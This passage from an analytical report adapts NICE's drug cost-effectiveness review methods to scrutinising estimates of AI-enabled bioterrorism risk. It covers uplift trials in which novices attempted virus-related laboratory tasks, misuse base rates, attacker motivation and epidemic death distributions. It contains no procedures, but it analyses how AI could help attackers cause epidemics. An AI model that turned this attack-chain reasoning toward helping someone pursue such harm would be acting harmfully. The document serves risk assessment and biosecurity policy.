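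**Survival extrapolation.** If the trial lasted two years, only 0.15 of the extra 1.07 years fall within it, and the other 86% of the benefit comes from a curve drawn beyond the data. Many curves can fit the same two years and then diverge. NICE therefore asks whether the projected survival is clinically plausible and agrees with outside data, such as records of earlier patients. It also warns that some curves understate the uncertainty beyond the trial.

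**Lasting treatment effect.** A company may assume that the drug keeps lowering the death rate for life. If the effect lasts only t years, after which patients die at the old rate, the gain in years is

(1 − e^(−0.28t)) × (1 ÷ 0.28 − 1 ÷ 0.4)

The cost-effectiveness ratio is £31,900 if the treatment effect lasts five years and £56,000 if it ends with the trial, and the trial data fit both assumptions equally well. NICE suggests scenarios in which the effect stops or fades, continues only during treatment, or outlasts treatment where that is plausible.

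A new drug looks better when the comparator is a poor treatment. If NHS patients already get a treatment that costs the same as the comparator in the company's model but has a death rate of 0.36, the ratio rises to £32,400.

**Quality-of-life values.** The ratio is £28,000 if the patients' quality of life is 0.6 instead of 0.7. These values depend partly on how the public rates different states of health. NICE (2026) explained that it had been using ratings from the early 1990s, and by August it had adopted newer ones. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a post for the drug industry's trade body, Lamb (2026) warns that the change could restrict access to drugs that improve life without extending it. The ratio for such a drug can therefore change without any new evidence about the drug.

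**Stopping rules.** A company can lower a drug's estimated cost by assuming that doctors will stop treatment for patients who don't respond. If patients stay on the drug longer and this raises the extra cost by 25%, the cost-effectiveness ratio rises to £30,000. NICE treats a stopping rule as a separate scenario, includes the cost of monitoring, and asks whether doctors could apply the rule in practice.

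| Change to the company's base case | Ratio per QALY |
|---|---|
| None | £24,000 |
| Effect lasts five years | £31,900 |
| Better comparator | £32,400 |
| Lower quality of life | £28,000 |
| Longer treatment | £30,000 |
| All four together | £62,700 |

Each change alone leaves the cost-effectiveness ratio below £35,000, but their effects multiply, so reviewers also test them together. To bring the combined ratio down to £35,000, the company would have to cut the drug's extra cost by 44%.

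Trials also often measure something other than survival or quality of life, such as tumour size. NICE calls this a surrogate outcome and grades the evidence that it predicts real benefit. From weakest to strongest, the grades are biological plausibility, a consistent association in observational studies, and a randomised trial in which a change in the surrogate came with a matching change in the final outcome.

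### NICE's rules for testing uncertainty

Deterministic analyses, such as tornado diagrams and best-case or worst-case runs, give each input one value. NICE accepts them as a way to find the inputs that matter most, but warns that they become less helpful for showing combined uncertainty as the number of inputs grows. Companies may also report switching values and should show how far each is from the best estimate. NICE does not consider them suitable for an input highly correlated with another influential one.

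NICE prefers a probabilistic analysis, such as a Monte Carlo simulation, for the main result. Where possible, the committee's preferred cost-effectiveness ratio should come from this analysis, unless the model is linear. Companies must justify their distributions, reflect any evidence of correlation between inputs and run enough simulations for the result to settle. They must also keep uncertain inputs in the analysis, because it is meant to capture that uncertainty. The company also reports the probability that the drug is cost-effective at thresholds of £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY.

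Scenario analysis covers structural uncertainty, such as doubt about which survival curve to use. NICE wants a representative range of plausible scenarios, each preferably run as its own probabilistic analysis. It allows an implausible scenario only to show that a source of doubt doesn't matter. For example, if even absurd assumptions about hospital staff time leave the conclusion unchanged, the committee doesn't need to examine staff time further. Companies must also justify the structure of each model afresh, because NICE does not accept previous use as a justification.

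Appraisals sometimes fall short of these rules for good reason. *Probabilistic analysis* describes one in which a full simulation took so long, and the reviewers had so many scenarios to run, that the main results were deterministic. The reviewers thought modelling the whole sequence of treatments was more important, and they ran a probabilistic analysis only for their own base case.

### How much the reviewers change

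Carroll and colleagues read 100 review reports, of which 93 contained at least one new analysis, with a median of seven. Among those 93, reviewers tested a matter of judgement in 89%, built a new base case in 48%, fixed an error in 35% and corrected a violation in 18%. A report might contain no new analysis because the company's model was very good, or because it was too poor to be worth repairing.

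Of the 100 appraisals, 81 had draft guidance, and in 33 of those the company's cost-effectiveness ratio was below £20,000. The committee kept the ratio below that level in nine, raised it above in four, and found no plausible or preferred ratio in the other 20. This sample is biased against companies, because the other 19 appraisals went straight to final guidance, and in 15 of them the company's ratio was also below £20,000. Even if all 15 stayed there, only half of the 48 low company ratios would have stayed below that level.

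The committees' first decisions were negative in 67 of the 81 drafts, but after companies submitted new analyses or lower prices, 72 of the 100 drugs were eventually recommended, sometimes for a limited group of patients. The reviewers' work clearly influenced 72% of the drafts that Carroll and colleagues could assess, and 47% of the final decisions. In the final documents, the committee's preferred cost-effectiveness ratio came from the reviewers in 27 cases, from the company in 23 and from both in 17. In the rest it was unclear or there was none.

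The study shows that the reviewers had influence, but not whether their estimates were more accurate than the companies', because nobody knows a drug's true cost-effectiveness ratio. The researchers also belonged to university teams that write such reviews, though no team assessed its own reviews. Their figures are more than a decade old, and NICE now recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates.

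### Objections

The three deadlines at the start of the process add up to 91 days, and the reviewers' report is still unfinished at that point. In 60 of the 81 appraisals with a draft, the reviewers then had more work to do before the final decision. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS patients get faster access to medicines under new pilots* (2026), ministers are testing ways to get some medicines to patients months earlier. Delay harms patients who need a good drug, but delaying the release of a dangerous AI model may prevent harm. A slow review can still be useless for AI if the developer replaces the model before the reviewers finish.

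Reviewers also rely on their own judgement. Two teams could disagree about how long a drug's effect lasts, and neither could prove the other wrong. A team whose job is to find assumptions that are too favourable to the drug may overlook ones that are too unfavourable. To guard against this, NICE sends the report to the company for a factual check, hears clinical and patient experts, and leaves the decision to a separate committee. These steps don't remove the judgement, but they make the disagreement public and give the company a chance to reply.

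The hardest objection to answer seems to be that companies can anticipate the critique. A company that expects reviewers to raise its cost-effectiveness ratio has a reason to submit a low one. It can also hold back part of its discount until the committee has refused once. The 23 discount offers made after a draft are consistent with that tactic, but also with companies learning that their price was too high. NICE expects companies to seek a suitable price arrangement from the start, and limiting them to one further offer after a draft makes waiting riskier.

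### What would carry over to AI risk estimates

A reviewer of an AI risk estimate can easily follow the same order, first fixing errors, then testing judgements one at a time, combining them and publishing her own base case. The table shows these steps for Righetti's AI scenario, using the hand-calculated 1.14% yearly chance of an epidemic and the illustrative 2% tolerance line.

| Change to the AI scenario | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
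|---|---|
| None | 1.14% |
| O at 33% for the two larger groups, as in Righetti's executive summary | 1.38% |
| Capable STEM graduates twice as likely to try as the rest | 1.69% |
| Both changes together | 2.07% |
| Both, with E at 16%, its value before he rounded it up | 1.66% |

The first two changes cross the line only in combination. The last one brings the estimate back below it.

NICE's rules on confidential information would also be useful for AI risk estimates. The reviewers and the committee see everything the company submits, while the public gets a redacted version. If someone challenges the secrecy, the company has to defend it publicly with evidence. Other interested parties can get the executable model if they sign a confidentiality agreement and use the model only to test its reliability. When a secret discount makes the exact ratio confidential, NICE says only whether the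 ratio is above or below the threshold. A reviewer of AI risk estimates could likewise report whether an estimate is above or below a threshold without publishing details that might help an attacker. METR's access to Anthropic's private data is a step in this direction, but other readers still can't rerun the analysis.

NICE also varies how much uncertainty it tolerates. Its committees can accept more when evidence is unusually hard to gather, as with rare diseases, but are cautious when a company has skipped studies it could reasonably have done. They want more certainty as the effect on the NHS budget grows. By the same standard, an AI developer would get some leeway because no one can run a trial of a catastrophe, but much less if it had skipped a feasible test of its safeguards.

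AI risk estimates differ from drug appraisals mainly in their lack of trial data. A drug company usually has randomised evidence that its product does something, and the dispute is about how far to project it. Researchers can run a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, but not of whether that help leads to more deaths. Test scores for AI models are surrogate outcomes, and NICE would mostly give their link to catastrophe its weakest grade, plausibility. AI risk estimates also depend on models, as company-funded cost-effectiveness analyses do, so Xie and Zhou's result is a reason to expect a similar bias, though it doesn't show how large that bias would be.

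Reviewers of AI risk estimates also rarely have an executable model to work on. NICE's reviewers change the company's own model, so the company can't easily blame the result on the reviewers' choice of structure. A reviewer who is given only a written safety argument has to build the model herself, and the developer can then dispute her model instead of her inputs. Submitting a spreadsheet with one cell per input alongside the estimate would avoid much of that dispute.

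Companies also have a reason to answer NICE's questions because NICE can refuse to recommend their product. The NHS is a large buyer and has to follow NICE's recommendations, so a company that ignores the questions may lose its NHS sales. An AI developer that ignores an outside reviewer can usually release its model anyway. A reviewer of AI risk estimates would need a regulator, an insurer or a major customer willing to act on her findings.

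Even with that power, the remedy would be harder to check. When a drug company cuts its price, anyone with the model can calculate the new cost-effectiveness ratio. A developer whose risk estimate is above the threshold would add safeguards, and the amount of risk they remove is another uncertain input, usually estimated by the developer itself.

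## Uplift: how much AI adds to an attacker's chances

Uplift is the factor by which access to an AI system raises an attacker's numbers, speed or chance of success. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

The people without AI should still have search engines and other ordinary tools. If U is 1, the AI makes no difference, and if U is 5, people succeed five times as often with it. If nobody succeeds without AI, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the system lets people do something they previously couldn't. In a small trial, the lack of successes may also be luck. If 2% of people can do a task without AI, there is about a one in five chance that nobody in a group of 76 will succeed.

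### Four forms of uplift

AI can increase the number of people able to attack, how often they try, the chance that an attempt succeeds, or the harm when one does. Faster work mostly counts as more frequent attempts, because someone who needs half the time can try twice as often. If the risk estimate is simply the product of these four factors, the uplifts multiply. Four uplifts of 1.2 give a total uplift of 2.07, so the risk more than doubles even though a developer could truthfully call each one a 20% increase.

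In Righetti's scenario, AI coaching changes the number of able people and the number of attempts, for a total uplift of about 7. A laboratory trial can measure only the change in the number of able people. An estimator who takes the total uplift from such a trial assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the other three forms of uplift equal 1.

A large uplift in novices' laboratory success may raise the total risk by much less. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and specialists to imagine a trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The participants' median forecast of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and helping novices would hardly change the number of accidents.

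### Marginal risk when uplift is close to 1

The risk that an AI system adds is

marginal risk = baseline risk × (U − 1)

Raising U from 1.1 to 1.2 doubles the marginal risk, while raising it from 7.0 to 7.1 adds less than 2%. An error of 0.1 is therefore serious in an estimate for a model that helps only a little, though harmless in a scenario with powerful AI coaching. Most trials are far too small to detect the difference between 1.1 and 1.2.

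### A randomised trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of AI uplift in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Righetti is one of the paper's senior authors. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

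Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the making of a virus, using low-risk materials. Assessors who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The uplift, as a ratio of the two rates, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

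The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded at that task with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people go through the steps in order and an early lead carries forward.

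Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. Their estimate of the uplift for a typical task is 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true value is above 1. The table applies these figures to the hand-calculated GovAI baseline of 0.16% a year, as if the uplift held for every attacker.

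| Uplift | Source of the figure | Added yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | Bottom of the trial's range | −0.04% |
| 1.1 | Illustration | +0.016% |
| 1.2 | Illustration | +0.032% |
| 1.42 | Trial's central estimate | +0.07% |
| 2.62 | Top of the trial's range | +0.26% |

The range therefore includes both negative and positive values for the added risk. A negative value would mean that AI hinders an attacker. This could happen because the models in the trial often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and following bad advice takes time. Still, the added risk is more likely to be positive than negative.

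The 1.42 figure is for a single task, and cubing it for three tasks in a row would give 2.9. The same statistical model, applied directly to the three core tasks, gives 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. In the GovAI model, L is the share of people who can do all the laboratory work, so 1.32 is the closer match.

It also matters whether the reviewer carries over the ratio or the difference, and neither choice is obviously right. The completion rate was 1.4 percentage points higher in the internet group than in the AI group, with a rough 95% range from 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. Righetti's baseline for STEM graduates is 1%, because he has a harder virus in mind. Multiplying that by 2.62 gives 2.6%, while adding 7 points gives 8%. With everything else at baseline, the yearly chance of an epidemic is then 0.21% using the ratio or 0.38% using the difference.

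### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

The trial found no significant difference from using AI, but this doesn't justify entering an uplift of 1, because too few people succeeded in either group to reliably detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and both turned out to be far lower. They calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

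Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking it equally likely that AI has no effect and that it doubles the odds of success. If she learns only that the result wasn't significant, she should move from 50:50 to about 60:40 in favour of no effect. The actual counts, four successes with AI and five without, are somewhat more informative and would move her to about 70:30. That is some evidence of no effect, but two more successes in the AI group would have raised the measured uplift from 0.79 to 1.18.

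Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test instead. Researchers decide in advance how large an uplift would matter, then check whether the data exclude it. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example. The trial's data comfortably exclude that, but they don't exclude a twofold uplift. If 6.6% of people succeed unaided, a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold uplift takes about 44 people in each group, and a twofold uplift takes about 440, by a standard approximation with a one-sided test.

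The trial supports the more limited claim that the models of mid-2025 had probably not crossed the threshold for Righetti's "AI Lab Coach" for novices like these. That threshold is 10 percentage points, and the top of the range for the difference is 7. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, expresses some confidence that there was no large effect and says a larger sample would be needed to estimate the effect precisely.

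### How an uplift figure comes out too low

A trial measures the combined effect of the model and the user's skill with it. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model diagnose a failed experiment. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found similarly weak elicitation, meaning that users did not draw out the model's full ability, when novices solved biology problems on a computer. On one test, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model working alone scored 49%. Attackers who are better at prompting could get more help than the participants in these trials did. However, people in the laboratory trial who used AI more heavily were not detectably more successful at growing cells, so more use alone may not be enough.

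Most trials test novices, but in the GovAI baseline biology PhDs make about three-quarters of the capable attempts. An uplift of 1.13 for the PhDs would add as much risk as an uplift of 1.39 for everyone else. An estimator who applies a novice trial's result to the whole chain has no evidence about uplift for the PhDs.

Short trials can also hide uplift. A determined attacker could work for longer than the trial's eight weeks. With more time, the AI group's lead at intermediate steps might have become a lead in finished work, although the internet group might just as easily have caught up.

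The models in a trial are also out of date by the time its results are published. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to METR (2026), and Hong and colleagues published six months after it ended. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined participants' chats and notebooks to see how much this matters. On one core task, the notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, although 56 had apparently chosen the right materials. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was up to 41%, not the 21% that had suggested poor technique was the main obstacle. Wrong advice explained some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

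By a rough calculation, better advice might have raised the AI group's success rate on that task to 32%. This assumes that all 60 people who requested materials had used the right ones correctly, and that 41% of them had then succeeded. The internet group's rate was 18%, so the uplift would have been about 1.75 instead of the 0.85 in the trial. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands.

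People using AI can do better than a model's own score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, because they can compare several models, ask follow-up questions and notice some errors. On one of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used, novices with AI scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. Developers sometimes treat the model's score as a ceiling on the help it can give, and so may underestimate uplift.

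The choice of comparison group can also lower the uplift estimate. If each of five generations of a model is 1.2 times as helpful as the one before, the fifth has an uplift of 2.5 over no AI at all, but a developer who compares each model only with its predecessor will report only 1.2. If the safety filters were on during a trial, the measured uplift already reflects their effect, so an estimator who then subtracts safeguard efficacy counts the protection twice.

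### How it comes out too high

Test scores can greatly overstate practical help. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR. Participants in the laboratory trial had access to o3 that summer, but it didn't clearly help them complete the work. Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 respondents to predict the trial's result. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30% without AI and 40% with it, and forecasters with strong track records were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%.

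Part of the reason may be that benchmark questions are tidier than laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* acknowledges that benchmarks built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday experiments. Professionals' experience seems similar. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

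An uplift figure can also be too high because someone misreads the statistic. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, an uplift of roughly 3.5. The gap between the odds ratio and the uplift is larger for easier tasks. If half of people succeed unaided, an odds ratio of 4.16 raises that to 81%, an uplift of only 1.6. An analyst should therefore convert an odds ratio to a ratio of probabilities before using it as a multiplier in a risk chain.

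Measured uplift also depends on the task. In the same study, novices with AI scored 78% on one coding task and those without it scored 17%, but on a virology design problem the AI group did slightly worse (53% against 58%). The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that problem, so the AI could add less. An estimate based only on the coding task would put the uplift at about 4.6. Participants in both studies also knew whether they had AI, which could have affected how hard they tried.

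The laboratory trial gave participants a laboratory and supplies, but real attackers would have to find a laboratory and buy supplies themselves. The trial's success rates are therefore too high for people working alone, but it isn't clear which way this biases the uplift, since AI might help with those steps too. METR thinks nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world.

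### What developers report

Until recently, few developers ran human uplift trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. That trial had groups of 8 to 10 people, who spent up to two days writing a plan, so it tested planning but not practical work.

In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic states its overall conclusions about uplift in words. It calls Sonnet 5's uplift "limited" for people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, and says it is uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already have the expertise. Anthropic judges that the more capable Mythos 5 falls short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

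These conclusions are useful to a reviewer because they draw attention to the people whom the novice trials leave out. But "limited" could mean an uplift of 1.1 or of 2, and the second adds ten times as much risk. A reviewer should ask for the ratio, its range and the comparison group.

Better uplift estimates are affordable. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and METR suggests running one about every six months to check the benchmark results that developers rely on between trials. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a regression to predict uplift from benchmark scores, but that needs many more trials than anyone has run. In the follow-up survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat trial with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. Those forecasts came before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of the failures involved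 the wrong materials or method.

METR's proposal works only if the developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. For a model that anyone can download, the trial would have to come before the release.

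## Misuse base rates and the size of the harm

Uplift multiplies the misuse base rate, so uplift matters only if somebody tries to do harm. No trial can measure how often people will try, or how many people would die if an attempt succeeded.

### Counting attempts

Cyberattacks are common enough to count, so *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes its baselines from historical frequencies, mostly from the last two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI. There are no deliberate epidemics to count, and the few recorded attempts are a poor sample of all attempts. Local police in the United States don't have to report an ideological plot that they stop themselves. Someone who works on a virus for two months and gives up probably leaves no record.

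Existing records can give a misleading base rate. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (US National Academies, 2023) discusses this problem for nuclear weapons. The Global Terrorism Database lists 13 events involving radiological weapons, but ten of them were the work of one person, who mailed envelopes of radioactive minerals to Japanese government offices over three days. If an analyst counts those ten as one event, the total falls to four and the estimated rate falls by a factor of about three.

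Past frequencies are also valid only if the system that produced them has not changed, as the National Academies point out. Terrorism comes in waves, and Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. An AI system that teaches laboratory skills would also change the conditions that produced past frequencies.

### What fifty clean years can rule out

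If an event has a yearly probability p and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of luck would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Fifty years without a deliberate epidemic are therefore consistent with a probability of up to 6% a year. That is forty times Righetti's baseline of 0.15% and well above the 1.05% he estimates for the scenario with AI coaching. Ruling out 1.05% would take about 285 years without a deliberate epidemic, and ruling out 0.15% would take 2,000.

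Years without an epidemic after a release are just as uninformative about whether it raised the risk. If the yearly risk had risen to 1.05%, there would still be a 90% chance of no epidemic in the next ten years, compared with 98.5% at the baseline.

For plots, the bound also depends on how many of them become public. If the record includes a fraction d of attempts, the bound is 3 ÷ (n × d). Suppose the record shows no attempt to make an epidemic virus by any of the 150,000 biology PhDs in the GovAI model's group over 31 years. With perfect records, R for that group could be at most 0.65 per million a year. Righetti's range goes up to 3 per million, which is compatible with a record of no attempts only if roughly four in five plots stay hidden.

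A probability forecast can also be sound even if the event never happens. In 2004 and 2005 the office of US Senator Richard Lugar asked 85 security experts about future attacks. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reanalysed the answers in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The experts gave a median probability of 20%, and an average of 32.6%, for a major biological terrorist attack within ten years. No such attack has happened since, and Booker and colleagues conclude that the experts predicted poorly.

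That verdict is too firm for biological attacks alone. If the chance of an attack is 20% per decade, there is an 80% chance of a decade without one and a 64% chance of two such decades in a row. The evidence is stronger when all four kinds of attack in the survey (nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological) are combined. If the average forecasts were right and the four kinds were independent, there was about a 20% chance that none would happen in ten years.

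Booker and colleagues also show that a record with no events does little to change a strong prior belief. When they combined the experts' ten-year forecasts of a nuclear attack with the record of no attacks, the average fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%. They offer this as an illustration because they doubt that the survey is a sound starting point. Far more answers fell between 50% and 59% than in the bands on either side, which suggests that many experts wrote "50%", and some of them may have meant "I don't know".

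### Getting below the bound

The historical record allows a rate of 6% a year, so an estimate as low as 0.15% needs other support, which the GovAI model gets from decomposition. Righetti's evidence for R counts everyone in a group, whether or not they could carry out an attack, so R can be applied to whole groups. This gives 0.6 attempts a year among STEM graduates, 2 among everyone else and 0.045 among biology PhDs, or about 2.6 a year worldwide. Only about one attempt in 330 comes from someone who could carry it out, and one in five of those becomes an epidemic. The baseline is low mainly because Righetti judges that nearly all would-be attackers are incompetent.

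Splitting a risk into steps is still useful. According to the National Academies, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons splits nuclear terrorism into acquiring, processing, fabricating and using the material, so that it can direct research to the least certain step. But splitting a question also changes people's answers. In one experiment the National Academies describe, people's separate estimates of the share of deaths from accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes added up to about 70% more than a single estimate for all unnatural causes.

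Righetti estimates R from reference classes, which are sets of comparable events with known frequencies. He counts a person as trying if they put in at least a month of serious effort. The table shows his reference classes, recalculated from the figures in his appendix.

| Reference class | Events and person-years | Attempts per million people a year |
|---|---|---|
| People with a degree who pursued biological agents, 1993–2024 | 6.5 in 630 million | 0.01 |
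| Cases that might have turned to an epidemic agent, 1970–2024 | 2.5 in 1.1 billion | 0.002 |
| Plots to kill a US president since the Second World War | 32 in 14 billion | 0.002 |
| Americans who hold extreme beliefs and act on them | A chain of estimates | 0.0005 |
| Value in the model for STEM graduates | | 0.03 |

The presidential row reveals an error in Righetti's main text. His appendix correctly gives one plot per 400 million person-years, but the main text gives 32 plots per 400 million and rounds the result to 0.1 per million. That 0.1 was the higher of the two estimates compared earlier, and using it raised the AI scenario to 2.7% a year. With the correct figure, the scenario comes to 0.5%. The model's 0.03 looks like the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between 0.01 and the mistaken 0.1. The corrected midpoint would be 0.005.

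His appendix ends with an overall rate of one in a billion, or 0.001 per million, with a range of 0.0002 to 0.02. The model uses 0.03 for STEM graduates, which is thirty times that rate and above the range. The appendix and the main text may come from different drafts. Either way, the model's input errs towards higher risk unless hidden plots make up the difference, which they might. If the true number of plots is thirty times the public number, as some specialists believe for ricin, the presidential yardstick gives 0.07 per million.

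Each row also depends on judgements that aren't visible in the division. The 2.5 cases come from researcher Rose Hadshar's database of organisations, with one strong candidate (the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo) and six "maybes". The model, however, is about lone attackers and very small groups. For the row on beliefs, Righetti estimated the number of people with apocalyptic or misanthropic views partly from the size of Reddit forums, then multiplied by the share who endorse violence, the share who act and the share who would choose a pandemic. The 90% range for American attempts is 0.0056 to 1.7 a year, a 300-fold spread.

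The most influential value of R, the one for biology PhDs, has the weakest support. None of the reference classes is specific to biology PhDs, and only a survey gives them a separate figure, which Righetti treats as an upper bound. Four of his reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to radicalise, and two argued the opposite.

### The change of motivation in the AI scenario

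Righetti doubles R for the two less expert groups. This assumption accounts for 46% of the marginal risk in the AI scenario, but no capability test could confirm it. One reviewer considered raising R but decided that it was "too speculative", and two others made the same point. Another reviewer expected attempts to rise in every group.

A reviewer can make the assumption explicit by linking R to laboratory success:

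new R = old R × (new L ÷ old L)^ε

If ε is 0, ability has no effect on motivation. If ε is 1, doubling people's chance of success doubles the number who try. Righetti doubles the number of STEM graduates who try when their chance of laboratory success rises elevenfold, which implies an ε of about 0.3. His baseline implies a larger ε, 0.64, because it makes PhDs 200 times as likely as "everyone else" to succeed in the laboratory and 30 times as likely to try. The table shows the effect of this and other changes to R.

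| Values of R | Baseline, yearly chance | AI scenario, yearly chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Righetti prints them | 0.16% | 1.14% | 7 |
| Held fixed when AI arrives | 0.16% | 0.69% | 4 |
| STEM graduates at 0.005, everyone else reduced in proportion, doubling kept | 0.13% | 0.39% | 3 |
| PhDs at the STEM graduates' baseline rate | 0.054% | 0.92% | 17 |
| Rising with ability, ε = 0.64 | 0.16% | 2.4% | 15 |

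The AI scenario crosses the illustrative 2% line when ε reaches about 0.55. This threshold is below the value implied by the differences between groups, but those differences may have other causes. PhDs may be more aware that such an attack is possible, and an AI coach wouldn't necessarily give other people the idea.

### Is intent rare enough to keep the risk low?

Some specialists think malicious intent is rare enough to limit the danger however capable people become. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and bombs are an easier way to get it. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, presumably in part because an epidemic would also kill their own supporters. Even COVID-19 does not seem to have increased either group's interest in biological weapons.

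Others reply that attackers held back because the task was so hard. *Dark Speculation* (2025) summarises an argument by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. AI could give the skills to people who want to use one but don't know how to make it. Righetti's interviewees named Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, the American mail bomber, as people who might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been accessible to them. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the September 11 attacks because of its scale and complexity, but later went ahead with it.

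If AI made every attempt technically successful, the yearly risk would be the number of attempts per year times E, which Righetti puts at 20%. The risk would stay below 1% a year only if there were fewer than one attempt worldwide every twenty years.

Hadshar's 2.5 cases in 54 years come to one every 22 years, just inside that limit. But a count of two or three is compatible with a long-run average more than twice as high, and it leaves out hidden plots. The database of people who pursued biological agents has 13 cases in 31 years. If all of them had chosen an epidemic virus, the risk would be about 8% a year or, with the GovAI model's R, an epidemic every two years. Rare intent is therefore a strong defence only if it is much rarer than the model assumes.

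A little evidence suggests that intent and ability go together. Among the 13 recorded cases, about half have a known level of education, and at least half of those people had a degree. In the GovAI model, "everyone else" outnumbers STEM graduates ten to one, so people with degrees seem to be heavily overrepresented among the cases. But this evidence rests on three or four people, and educated plotters may be more likely to get far enough to be noticed. It also can't show what happens when AI gives the same person more ability.

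Evidence that AI itself changes motivation is even weaker. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates attempts, success and severity separately, and assigns lower confidence to increases in attempts and severity than to increases in success.

The National Academies warn that analysts usually assume adversaries behave consistently, which fits states and organised groups better than lone attackers, who may be opportunistic or idiosyncratic. They accept that expert judgement is often the only evidence available, and ask analysts to show their assumptions and how these affect the result. They also suggest that answering narrower questions may help decision-makers more than estimating the overall risk. For R, one such question is what share of the plots known to police ever appear in public databases. Government agencies could answer it from their own files, replacing the guess about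 hidden plots with a measurement.

### The size of the harm

Epidemics vary so much in size that a typical one is a poor guide to the average. Righetti illustrates this for his reviewers with an attack that has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. He gives the mean as 1.4 million deaths and attributes two-thirds of it to the worst case, but his inputs give a mean of 1.05 million, with 96% of it from the worst case.

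The same thing happens with D. In the lognormal version fitted earlier, the 5% of epidemics that kill more than 10 million people account for 40% of the mean of 2.7 million deaths. Righetti shows that discarding those epidemics lowers the mean to 1.7 million. At the hand-calculated rate of 1.14% a year, expected deaths in the AI scenario would then fall from about 30,000 a year to 19,000. The 10 million cap also rules out an epidemic as deadly as COVID-19.

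The choice of distribution can matter even more than the cap. Righetti cites research that fits past epidemics with a Pareto distribution, or power law, in which the chance of exceeding x deaths is

P(D > x) = (10,000 ÷ x)^α

for epidemics of at least 10,000 deaths. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. The table compares his lognormal range with a power law in which α is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. An epidemic above the cap counts as if it had killed exactly that number.

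| Cap on deaths | Mean, lognormal | Mean, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2.1 million | 0.6 million |
| 100 million | 2.6 million | 2.0 million |
| 1 billion | 2.7 million | 6.3 million |

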